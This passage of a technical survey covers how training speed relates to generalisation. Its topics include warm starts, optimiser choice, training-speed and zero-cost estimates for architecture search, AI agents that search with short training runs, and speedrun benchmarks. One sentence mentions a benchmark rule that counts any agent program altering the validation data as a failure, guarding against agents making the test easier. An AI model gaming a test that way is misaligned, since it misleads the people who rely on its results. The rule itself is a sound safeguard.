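| 18-layer residual network | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| 18-layer residual network | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
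| 18-layer residual network | SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The residual networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly from either starting point, so the drop in test accuracy was entirely due to the generalisation gap. The accuracy of logistic regression hardly fell, because its loss function is convex and the starting point has little influence on where training ends.

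Even a few epochs on half the data were enough to harm later generalisation, although both halves came from the same source and the old weights should have been a good starting point. When Ash and Adams tried different learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks did generalise as well as randomly initialised ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights also had little in common with their starting weights, so they had apparently lost what they learned in the first round, along with the benefit of the warm start.

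A likely cause is that a warm-started network already classifies the old examples confidently. These produce small gradients, while the new ones produce large gradients and dominate the updates. Ash and Adams reduced this imbalance with a method they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, they change every weight by the rule

new weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a rectifier network with L layers and no biases or batch normalisation, shrinking the weights multiplies the outputs by λᴸ but leaves the order of the classes the same. With λ = 0.6 and five layers, the outputs shrink to about 8% of their size. The network keeps its answers but becomes much less confident in them, so the old examples produce sizeable gradients again.

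They tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving a residual network 1,000 more images at a time. With λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one trained from random weights each time, and it trained much faster. Somewhat smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than random starts, and training was still faster. The method kept much of the speed and removed the loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that speed did not cause the loss.

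The size of the effect depends on the rest of the training setup. None of these experiments used data augmentation or reduced the learning rate during training. Penalties on large weights did not remove the problem, but Liu and colleagues found that momentum or data augmentation could largely undo the effect of a much worse start. Warm starts can also help when the new dataset is small, which is why pretraining on a related task is common. Ash and Adams found that this advantage often disappeared as the new dataset grew, and that shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the warm and random starts.

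### Optimisers and the solutions they find

Research on optimisers has concentrated on how fast they reduce the loss. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that this emphasis comes from convex problems, where the choice of optimiser affects only how quickly training reaches the best loss. In a deep network, the optimiser also affects which minimum the network converges to. They suggest choosing an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it tends to find.

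A faster optimiser does not necessarily find a worse solution. Pascanu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Amari and colleagues on second-order optimisers, which include K-FAC. According to this work, correcting for curvature should improve generalisation when the labels are noisy, while plain gradient descent should generalise better when they are clean.

In their own experiments, which were on forgetting, they trained small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, whereas Shampoo also accounts for how a change to one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training on each version when test error was lowest, so that differences in speed would not determine the result.

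The networks trained with Shampoo ended with the highest average accuracy on all three versions because they had forgotten less of the earlier ones. Their internal representations also used fewer dimensions, which may have left more room for later tasks. In a second experiment, networks learned the ten digits two at a time. With Adam, they ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, they kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. The networks were very small, and Pascanu and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not as an argument for using Shampoo.

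They also describe an optimiser that gives up speed on purpose. It multiplies the step for each weight by a power of that weight's current size:

step for weight θ = −η × |θ|^β × gradient

With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore grow very slowly, and training mostly relies on the weights that are already large. This is equivalent to Powerpropagation, an existing method that produces networks with so many weights near zero that most can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Training is less stable and needs careful tuning to reach the usual performance.

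## How is training speed used to choose architectures?

A common way to choose between many architectures is to train each one briefly, rank them by performance, and finish training only the best. This saves much computation and usually removes the poor networks. It is less reliable for choosing between good ones, partly because a network that performs better early in training can perform worse by the end.

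### The cost of full training

Neural architecture search automates the choice of a network's layers and connections. A search method proposes candidates from a set of allowed architectures, called the search space, and must estimate how well each would perform after full training. These estimates take most of the computation.

Training 100 small CIFAR-10 networks from the benchmark NAS-Bench-201 takes over 15 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), according to *OptiProxy-NAS* (Lyu, Cui and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, training all 15,625 architectures in the benchmark would take one processor more than three months. DARTS, another popular search space, contains over 10¹⁸ architectures, so no search can train more than a tiny fraction of them.

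The simplest shortcut is early stopping, which trains each candidate for a few epochs and compares validation accuracies. Other low-fidelity methods, which are approximations that take less computation, use a smaller network or part of the data. Brandimarte, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, describe Hyperband, which stops weak candidates early and gives promising ones more epochs or data.

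Learning-curve extrapolation predicts a network's final performance from the start of its training run. It can rank networks better than early stopping, but it requires fitting a prediction model to networks that have finished training. *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (Ru, Schut and colleagues, 2020) tested a version that needed about 100 such networks. Training them for 200 epochs each takes 20,000 epochs in total, enough to train 2,000 candidates for 10 epochs each.

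### The training speed estimate

Ru and colleagues proposed ranking candidates by the sum of their training losses. The team included Lyle and Schut, whose earlier work connected such sums to the marginal likelihood. If L_t is the average loss over the minibatches of epoch t, the training speed estimate (TSE) after T epochs is

TSE = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

A network that learns quickly has a low sum of training losses. Estimating performance from this sum needs no validation data and almost no extra computation, because training already calculates the losses.

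The first few epochs can be erratic, so Ru and colleagues also tried two versions that give more weight to recent epochs. TSE-E adds up only the last E epochs, and TSE-EMA, a moving average, reduces the weight of each earlier epoch by a factor γ:

TSE-E = L_(T−E+1) + … + L_T

TSE-EMA = L_T + γL_(T−1) + γ²L_(T−2) + … + γ^(T−1)L₁

Suppose network A has losses of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 in its first four epochs, and network B has 1.6, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The full sum ranks B first, with 4.4 against 4.6 for A, because B's early losses were lower. TSE-E with E = 1 ranks A first, with 0.6 against 0.8 for B. TSE-EMA with γ = 0.9 still ranks B slightly ahead, with 3.67 against 3.75 for A.

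### How well it ranks networks

Ru and colleagues tested the estimates on these networks:

| Search space | Networks | Epochs of full training | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | 6,466 | 200 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, reduced ImageNet |
| DARTS | 5,000 | 100 | CIFAR-10 |
| ResNet and ResNeXt | 50,000 | 100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Randomly wired networks | 552 | 250 | Flowers102 |

The 6,466 networks are all the distinct ones in NAS-Bench-201, since many of its 15,625 descriptions produce the same network. ResNet and ResNeXt are families of residual networks.

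TSE-E and TSE-EMA had the highest rank correlation with final test accuracy in every search space when given at most half of the full training budget. They also stayed competitive when ranking only the top 1% of the residual networks, which are harder to rank because they are so similar. On NAS-Bench-201, searches guided by 10 epochs of TSE-EMA found good networks sooner than searches guided by validation accuracy measured after either 10 or all 200 epochs.

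Another test used weight sharing, in which one large network contains all the candidates. RandNAS, FairNAS and MultiPaths are methods for training the large network. Each candidate inherits its weights from that network, so it needs little or no training of its own, but the resulting ranking often differs from the ranking of separately trained networks. Ru and colleagues trained randomly chosen candidates for 100 more minibatches and ranked them by the sum of the losses on those minibatches or by validation accuracy.

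| Search space and method | Rank correlation, TSE | Rank correlation, validation accuracy | Mean accuracy of TSE's top 10 (%) | Mean accuracy of validation's top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.44 | 92.67 | 91.47 |
| NAS-Bench-201, FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.56 | 92.70 | 91.73 |
| NAS-Bench-201, MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.67 | 92.63 | 91.77 |
| DARTS, RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.11 | 93.64 | 93.20 |

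If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.70 means that about 75% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 65% for a correlation of 0.44. On DARTS, only about 60% and 54% of pairs are in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. The advantage for the top 10 on DARTS is also only 0.44 points. The "true" accuracies there come from a model trained to predict them.

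### Speed or current loss?

TSE-E worked best with a window of one epoch. So in most of these experiments, the most useful number was close to the current training loss, and adding losses from earlier epochs made the ranking worse. This weakens the connection to the marginal likelihood, which depends on the whole learning curve.

Ru and colleagues argue that the sum still matters, because the average loss over an epoch predicted final accuracy much better than the loss on a single minibatch. But averaging also removes noise, which could explain the improvement. An epoch of 50,000 images contains about 390 minibatches of 128, and the loss on any one of them depends partly on which images it includes. Follow-up tests in *Appendix of Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (Ru, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) fit this explanation, since averaging over 30% of an epoch worked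 almost as well as averaging over all of it.

There is some evidence that earlier losses help when training is very short, since TSE-EMA beat TSE-E in the first epochs. The experiments used γ = 0.999, which gives the first of 10 epochs 99% of the weight of the last, so TSE-EMA was nearly the same as the plain sum.

The success of the training loss may also reflect fitting more than generalisation. The appendix gives three NAS-Bench-201 networks as an example, with these averages over the last 10 epochs on CIFAR-100:

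| Network | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.36 | 70 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.30 | 67 |
| C | 0.69 | 1.29 | 64 |

Training loss ranks the three networks correctly by accuracy, while validation loss ranks them in reverse. Ru and colleagues attribute the reversal to networks becoming overconfident as training continues, when their probabilities grow more extreme and each remaining mistake adds more to the validation loss. Network C also never fitted its training data well. All the networks trained for the same number of epochs, so a low training loss could identify the networks that had fitted more of the data without showing which would generalise best if their training losses were equal.

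The estimate weakens once most candidates have fitted the data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with final accuracy dropped slightly after about epoch 150 of 200, as many training losses approached zero. The correlation did not drop on the reduced ImageNet, where no network's training loss fell below 0.1. Ru and colleagues recommend switching to validation accuracy near the end of training, when it is the better guide. To decide when to switch, they suggest fully training as few as 10 networks, finding the earliest epoch at which one overfits, and stopping the use of TSE at 90% of that point.

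Every comparison also used the same training settings for all the networks being ranked. Ru and colleagues repeated the DARTS test with different learning rates, schedules and batch sizes, but did not vary them within a ranking. Jiang and colleagues found that dropout tends to slow training while narrowing the generalisation gap, so a search that used TSE to choose the amount of dropout would tend to choose too little.

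### When learning curves cross

Any ranking from a short run assumes that the leaders will stay ahead. Suppose the losses of two networks after t steps are

first network: 2.0 + 3t^(−0.5)

second network: 1.8 + 4t^(−0.4)

| Steps | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| 500 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.90 |

The first network learns faster at the start but levels off at 2.0, while the second keeps improving towards 1.8. The curves cross near step 500. A search that stopped at step 100 would discard the network that is better in the long run.

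Adding up past losses delays the correction. The second network has the lower current loss from about step 500, but its summed loss stays higher until about step 1,560 because the sum includes its slow start. This may be one reason why the single-epoch window worked best. Extrapolating the curves could in principle predict the crossing, but noise makes it difficult to tell from the first 100 steps whether a curve will level off at 2.0 or 1.8.

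Changing the learning rate can also make curves cross, as it did in the experiments by Li, Wei and Ma. A short run that ends before such a change can make the wrong network look better.

### How soon do rankings settle?

Rankings can settle within a few epochs when the candidates differ a lot. *Q-PhotoNAS* (Elnakhal, Marchisio and colleagues, 2026) trained 24 randomly chosen networks that combine ordinary layers with a simulated optical quantum circuit. On 5,000 MNIST images, the ranking at epoch 2 had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the ranking by accuracy at epoch 20. On 1,000 images from a smaller set of digits, the correlation was 0.758 at epoch 4 and 0.950 at epoch 5. The search space included learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.008, so some candidates were probably easy to rule out. The comparison also ended at epoch 20 on the same small datasets, whereas the networks selected by the search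 trained for 100 epochs on all the data.

Comparisons with longer training runs show weaker or less certain agreement. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, trained 20 transformers for five minutes and for two hours, and found a rank correlation of 0.54, which means the two runs put roughly 69% of pairs in the same order. Wijaya concludes that the short run can detect large improvements but cannot separate similar architectures. *Transformer-Guided Swarm Intelligence for Frugal Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports a statistically significant correlation between 10-epoch and 100-epoch results for 15 networks. With so few networks, a correlation only a little above 0.5 would be significant.

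Short training runs are better for ranking candidate architectures against each other than for judging them against a fixed standard. Brandimarte and colleagues studied NAS-Bench-201 on CIFAR-100, scoring each network by its accuracy minus penalties for slow or memory-hungry designs. The scores after 12 and 200 epochs had a rank correlation of 0.874, partly because the penalties were the same both times. But the scores were 0.21 lower on average after 12 epochs. A search that applied the threshold meant for fully trained networks at that point would have rejected 99.1% of the networks that scored in the top half after 200 epochs.

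Brandimarte and colleagues also tested filters that predict each candidate's 12-epoch score and discard those with low predictions without training them. When the filters discarded about 40% of candidates, they lost 30% to 40% of the good ones, little better than discarding at random. Most of this loss probably came from prediction errors, because discarding the bottom 40% by actual 12-epoch score would lose only about 7% of the good candidates if the scores were normally distributed.

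Short runs can still make a search much cheaper if it trains the finalists fully. Lyu and colleagues compared searches that used 5 epochs per candidate with searches that used 200. To reach the same validation accuracy, the short-run search needed these totals:

| Dataset | Total epochs, short runs | Total epochs, full training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,200 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,500 | 20,000 |
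| Reduced ImageNet | 7,250 | 20,000 |

On CIFAR-10, full training gradually overtook short runs as a way to choose architectures as the total compute budget grew. With enough computation, scoring fewer candidates accurately became more useful than scoring many roughly.

### AI agents that search with short runs

Language models can now write and test architectures themselves, so a person no longer has to define the search space, but they still depend on short runs. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes a widely used task, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent improves the training program of a transformer with about 50 million parameters. The agent can change the architecture, the optimiser and most other settings, but each run lasts only 300 seconds.

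Wijaya used a smaller version of this task to measure how much the architecture contributes. An agent changed one thing at a time in an 8.6-million-parameter transformer, trained it for five minutes, and kept the change if validation loss improved. A second agent could adjust only settings such as the learning rate and batch size. The study included 3,106 runs across English text, proteins and SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters.

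On English text, changes to the architecture produced 81% of the total improvement. On SMILES, the agent that could change the architecture improved the loss by 0.010 bits per byte, while the agent that could change only the settings improved it by about 0.015. This difference cannot be due to short runs being misleading, because Wijaya also compared the two agents after five-minute runs. The first agent may have spent too many of its roughly 100 attempts on architectures that did not help. It is less certain whether either agent's gains would persist with longer training, because the correlation between five-minute and two-hour results was 0.54.

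In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) use short runs only to draw up a shortlist, so small ranking errors are less likely to rule out the best network. A language model proposes up to 160 architectures, and each trains for 30% of its planned epochs. The best eight then train fully, and the one with the best validation result becomes the starting point for a conventional search, which swaps the network's parts for alternatives. This search can also multiply the learning rate by between 0.25 and 4, since a new part may need a different rate.

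This system beat published results on 11 of 17 tasks, although each result comes from a single run. The language model improved its designs quickly and then stopped making progress. The conventional search usually improved them further, reducing the error from 45.08% to 38.71% on a task with images projected onto a sphere, but it did not help on two tasks.

Some agents also check their short runs against full ones as they go. *ArchPilot* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains each candidate for one epoch on 10% of the data and combines several measurements, including the validation loss with noise added to the inputs. Once five candidates have trained fully, it adjusts the weight of each measurement to match the results of full training. On 75 machine-learning competitions, with 2.5 GPU-hours for each, its average position was 61% of the way down the leaderboard, compared with 65% for the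 best rival agent. The agents differ in other ways too, so the short runs may not account for the whole improvement.

*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) examines how agents choose between candidate programs when they have only 5 or 30 minutes for pilot experiments. The agents typically train for fewer epochs, use part of the data and remove ensembles (groups of models that make predictions together). More time led to better choices, but with diminishing returns.

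A better final score does not necessarily mean the agent found a better architecture. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that the same agent can score higher just by making more attempts and keeping the best. When short runs are noisy, the best of many attempts is also likely to have been lucky, so its short-run score tends to overstate its advantage.

### Speedruns

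A speedrun sets a target loss and measures how long training takes to reach it. In the best-known one, the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors train a language model on eight H100 processors until its validation loss on FineWeb, a collection of web text, falls below 3.28. *Aster* (2026) reports that the record has fallen from 45 minutes to 95.2 seconds, a 28-fold improvement. The contest also produced Muon, an optimiser that developers have since used to train large language models.

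With the loss fixed, the result is the time taken to reach it, which depends on the number of steps and the duration of each. *Progress over Points* (2025) argues that a new record strongly implies an innovation in language modelling. *Aster* reports a counterexample, in which an AI system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by using the processor's memory better and avoiding repeated calculations. These changes made the steps faster without improving what the model learned from each one.

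Training times also depend on the hardware. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 of the human records, and compared the agents' results with those of human programs rerun on the same machines. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also reran earlier entries on its own processors. It counted any program that changed the validation data as a failure, so that an agent could not win by making the test easier.

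Counting training steps instead of seconds removes the effect of faster code. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* counts steps in an optimiser version of the contest and covers 153 runs by 18 AI models. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps and closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting program and the human record.

The choice of target loss can still determine which network ranks as faster. With the two example curves, the first network reaches a loss of 2.30 in 100 steps and the second in about 180. For a target of 2.03, the first needs 10,000 steps and the second about 1,260. The first network would never reach 1.95.

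## Can trainability be measured before training, and does it predict quality?

Scores computed on untrained networks can rank architectures well in some search spaces but are unreliable in others, and few measure trainability alone. Counting a network's weights or arithmetic operations often works about as well. Some recent searches therefore use such scores only to help decide which networks to train first.

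### Telling inputs apart

A zero-cost proxy is a score computed on an untrained network and meant to predict its accuracy after training. Computing one usually means passing a single minibatch forward, and often backward, through the network with random weights. *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) reports that this takes about a thousandth of the computation of a conventional short training run.

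*Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020) scores a network by how differently it responds to different inputs. Each input gets a binary code, with a 1 for every rectifier it activates and a 0 for every rectifier that outputs zero. Two inputs with the same code lie in the same linear region, a part of the input space where the network computes a single linear function, so it is hard to train the network to separate them.

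Let N be the number of rectifiers and d(i, j) the number of places where the codes of inputs i and j differ. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix K:

K_ij = N − d(i, j)

score = log det K

With four rectifiers and two inputs, the diagonal entries of K are 4. If the codes differ in two places, the other entries are 2, the determinant is 12 and the score is about 2.5. If the codes differ everywhere, the determinant is 16 and the score is about 2.8. If they are identical, the determinant is zero and the score is minus infinity.

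An earlier version of the score, Jacobian covariance, compares how the output responds to small changes in each input. Both versions are similar to mean-field theory, in which a network becomes untrainable when all inputs look alike by the last layer. However, they measure only the part of the theory that concerns the forward pass, and give little information about the size of the gradients.

Replacing the images with random noise hardly changed the scores, so the scores mostly reflect the architecture rather than the dataset. A search using this score took 30 seconds on one processor to find a NAS-Bench-201 network with 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best network in the search space reaches 94.37%.

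### Scores from pruning

Many other scores come from pruning, which removes the least important weights from a network. ICLR Blog Track's *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022) distinguishes them from scores that researchers designed for architecture search. Abdelfattah and colleagues turned pruning scores into scores for whole networks by adding up the values for all the weights. For a weight θ and loss L, three of them are

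SNIP: |θ × ∂L/∂θ|

GraSP: −θ × (H × gradient)_θ

SynFlow: θ × ∂R/∂θ

SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. GraSP instead estimates how much the size of the gradient would change, using the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A simpler score, the gradient norm, adds up the sizes of the gradients.

SynFlow uses no data and replaces the loss with a quantity R that multiplies weights together. In a chain with one neuron per layer and weights of 2 and 3, R is 6. Each weight contributes 6 to the score, so the score is 12. Adding a third layer with a weight of 1 leaves R at 6 but raises the score to 18, even though the new layer only passes its input on. In a wider network, R is the sum of the products along all paths from input to output, so extra neurons also raise the score. SynFlow therefore measures the network's size as well as how strongly signals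 pass through it.

### Conditioning and linear regions

Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, measure trainability more directly. Their method, TE-NAS, calculates the untrained network's neural tangent kernel on a sample of images and uses the kernel's condition number, κ, which is low when the network is easy to train. TE-NAS also counts the network's linear regions to measure expressivity, which is how complicated a function the network can compute.

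On NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's coefficient with test accuracy was −0.42 for the condition number κ and 0.5 for the number of regions. The network with the lower κ was therefore the more accurate one in about 71% of pairs. Both scores favoured 3 × 3 convolutions, but κ also favoured skip connections, while the region count also favoured 1 × 1 convolutions. TE-NAS ranks the candidates on each score and adds the two ranks.

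Its search begins with a network that contains every allowed operation on every connection. In each round, it measures how removing each operation would change the two scores, then removes the least useful operation from each connection. NAS-Bench-201 has six connections with five possible operations each, so the search scores 84 trial removals instead of 15,625 architectures.

The search took about 26 minutes on one processor and found networks with these mean test accuracies:

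| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by TE-NAS | 93.90 | 71.24 | 42.38 |
| Standard residual network | 93.97 | 70.86 | 43.63 |
| Best in the search space | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |

TE-NAS did better than most of the slower search methods it was compared with, but no better overall than a residual network designed by hand. In the larger DARTS space, it took 0.05 GPU-days to find a network with a test error of 2.63% on CIFAR-10. Other searches of that space took 0.1 to 1.5 GPU-days and found networks with errors of 2.50% to 3.00%.

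Good conditioning cannot guarantee good generalisation, because very deep chaotic networks have a κ near 1 but only memorise their training data. Counting linear regions may not exclude these networks either, since they also separate inputs sharply. A follow-up paper, *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2021), added a third score based on the untrained network's kernel predictions for new images. This score correlated more strongly with test accuracy than with training accuracy, whereas the region count correlated more strongly with training accuracy. κ had a correlation of −0.59 with both training and test accuracy.

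### Different search spaces

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested several scores on four benchmarks. NAS-Bench-101 contains 423,000 image classifiers, NAS-Bench-NLP about 14,000 recurrent language networks, and NAS-Bench-ASR 8,242 speech recognisers. The table gives Spearman's coefficients between each score and final accuracy, using the CIFAR-10 results for NAS-Bench-201:

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | NAS-Bench-NLP | NAS-Bench-ASR |
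|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| SNIP | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| GraSP | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.16 | – |
| SynFlow | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Jacobian covariance | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.38 |

Only SynFlow was consistently useful, and its correlation outside NAS-Bench-201 was about half as strong. Jacobian covariance was the best score for language networks, but it ranked speech networks the wrong way round and failed on a collection of well-known image classifiers with unrelated designs.

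Ru and colleagues found that SynFlow's correlation fell from 0.74 on NAS-Bench-201 to below 0.2 on DARTS. SNIP and Jacobian covariance also did badly on DARTS, and all three ranked networks less well than the training loss on the first few minibatches. Even on NAS-Bench-201, after six or seven epochs the training speed estimate overtook the scores computed without training, and it can keep improving with more training.

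The fall on DARTS is probably partly because the candidates are similar. Mellor and colleagues found a Kendall's coefficient of 0.467 for their newer score on DARTS networks that varied in width and depth as well as connections. These differences are easier to detect than a change of one operation between networks of the same size.

### Counting weights instead

Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020) compared eight scores with two much simpler ones, the number of weights and the number of arithmetic operations per input, in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*. On NAS-Bench-201 and a DARTS benchmark, the number of weights ranked networks better than every score except the newer one by Mellor and colleagues. That score did poorly on families of residual networks, where SynFlow did better.

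SynFlow was strongly biased towards large networks. SNIP and the gradient norm were biased towards networks without skip connections, whose gradients exploded, because both scores add up quantities that grow with the gradient. They can therefore give high scores to networks that are hard to train. This makes the sum over all weights a poor measure of trainability, but it is not a flaw when SNIP is used for pruning, which compares weights within one network. The two scores based on distinguishing between inputs were biased towards shallow networks and small filters, and had trouble identifying the very best architectures.

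Most of the scores ranked architectures similarly when Ning and colleagues replaced the images with random noise. This limits what we can learn from them about generalisation. A score that uses neither real images nor labels is the same whether the network will learn the true labels or memorise random ones. It can still predict accuracy if some designs suit natural images in general, but then it summarises past experience with architectures and does not measure how well a network will learn a particular task.

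Size may predict quality well in these benchmarks because every network is trained with the same recipe and most train successfully with it, so larger networks can fit more of the data. Size would be a much worse predictor among the plain networks in the degradation experiments, where adding layers raised the training error.

### Combining scores

A score can be useful even if it ranks networks no better than size does, as long as its errors are different. Abdelfattah and colleagues compared each pair of NAS-Bench-201 networks by a majority vote of SynFlow, Jacobian covariance and SNIP. This raised Spearman's coefficient from 0.74 for SynFlow alone to 0.82. But Ning and colleagues found that a vote of the three best scores was no better than the best one alone, so the benefit depends on which scores are combined.

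*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) examined 13 scores on 28 tasks, including the number of weights and the number of operations. It found that the scores contain complementary information. Adding them to a model that learns to predict accuracy from trained networks considerably improved its predictions. Correcting the scores for known biases, such as favouring large networks, could also improve them.

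*AZ-NAS* (2024) combines several scores without training a prediction model. In 2026, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, compared it with a new single score and with older ones on NAS-Bench-201. These are the Kendall's coefficients:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynFlow | 0.561 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
| TE-NAS | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.523 |
| Mellor and colleagues' newer score | 0.571 | 0.607 | 0.605 |
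| Number of operations | 0.623 | 0.586 | 0.545 |
| InTrain | 0.669 | 0.671 | 0.675 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.712 | 0.696 | 0.673 |

On CIFAR-10, counting operations orders about 81% of network pairs correctly, compared with 83% for InTrain and 86% for AZ-NAS. Both methods beat counting by more on the reduced ImageNet, where they each score 84% and counting scores 77%. AZ-NAS includes a measure of complexity, so part of its success comes from network size.

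### What InTrain measures

InTrain multiplies a measure of what the network can represent by a measure of its gradients. The first, geometric capacity, asks how many directions a layer's outputs really use. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of those outputs, the effective number of directions is

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

Four equal eigenvalues give a PR of 4, while a single non-zero eigenvalue gives a PR of 1. The geometric capacity γ is the sum of log PR over the layers.

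For the second part, Zhou and colleagues take the gradient of each group of weights, such as those of one layer, and divide the standard deviation of its entries by the largest absolute entry. The sum of these ratios over all groups is o, which they call optimisation resilience. For a network with L layers, the score is

InTrain = γ × (1 + o) / log(L + 1)

The score uses random noise as input and random labels. On NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's coefficient was 0.61 for the first part of the score alone, 0.63 for the second and 0.67 for their product. Adding the two parts gave only 0.59. On NAS-Bench-101, the full score reached 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the number of operations and 0.43 for the number of weights.

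InTrain, which stands for intrinsic trainability, reflects how evenly the gradient is spread within a layer, and this does not clearly measure whether a network can train. The score hardly responds to gradients that vanish or explode from layer to layer, because multiplying a layer's gradient by 1,000 multiplies its standard deviation and its largest entry equally, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

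The score also grows with depth. Going from 20 to 40 similar layers would double γ and nearly double 1 + o but raise the divisor by only 22%, so the score would roughly triple. Some of its correlation with accuracy may therefore still come from size.

Searches with a fixed amount of computation per network are a better test, because the score cannot win just by choosing a larger network. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues report these accuracies for searches guided by InTrain, AZ-NAS and ZiCo, an earlier score based on gradient statistics:

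| Operations per image | InTrain (%) | AZ-NAS (%) | ZiCo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 450 million | 78.9 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| About 600 million | 79.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| About 1 billion | 81.3 | 81.1 | 80.5 |

InTrain and AZ-NAS differ by at most 0.3 points. A comparison with randomly chosen networks of the same size would show how much either score contributes.

### A starting point for real training

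An architecture search can use a score that takes little compute without relying on it alone. Abdelfattah and colleagues scored many more architectures than they could train, then started a conventional search from the highest-ranked ones. On NAS-Bench-101, a search that used such scores matched the accuracy of the best previous method four times faster.

*QuaNAS* (Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores a smaller role. It starts with two predictions for each candidate, one from earlier searches on other datasets and one from zero-cost proxies. It then trains up to 100 candidates briefly, one at a time, and updates how much it relies on each prediction after each run.

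Across 12 new datasets, the best single proxy differed from task to task, and its Kendall rank correlation with accuracy after short training ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. On all three text datasets the best proxy was the number of weights, and on two of them another proxy had a correlation of −0.39.

Satria and colleagues measure a search by its regret. This is the gap between the best network found so far and the best candidate, divided by the gap between the median candidate and the best, and averaged over the 100 runs. Lower is better. Averaging their results by type of data gives:

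| Data | Datasets | Train in order of average proxy rank | Train in random order | QuaNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Time series | 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Text | 3 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Tables | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Ranking by proxies helped greatly with images and time series, made no difference for tabular data, and was much worse than random choice for text. Over all 12 datasets, it was no better than random search.

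QuaNAS did well mainly because of the earlier searches. Removing them raised its average regret from 0.058 to 0.099. Removing the proxies raised it to 0.079, but about half of that increase came from one dataset, and the difference was not statistically significant. QuaNAS also learned small weights for the proxies before each search, between −0.07 and 0.06, compared with 0.09 to 0.75 for the earlier searches.

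These results concern accuracy after short training, which did not reliably rank the very best candidates by their accuracy after full training. Computing the proxies also took an average of 83 seconds per search, enough time for roughly 14 more short training runs at about 6 seconds each.

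## Does the link hold for large language models?

For language models, faster optimisation usually means a lower test loss at a fixed budget, because these models train on most of their text only once. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then train it further on examples of particular tasks (fine-tuning). The link between faster optimisation and performance after fine-tuning is weaker, and several choices that raise the pre-training loss have improved the fine-tuned model.

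### When most of the text is new

One-pass training leaves almost no generalisation gap, because a model gains little by memorising passages it will not see again. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rival optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, the training loss and the loss on held-out text followed roughly the same course. The choice of optimiser affected how quickly the models learned, but not how much of that learning carried over to new text.

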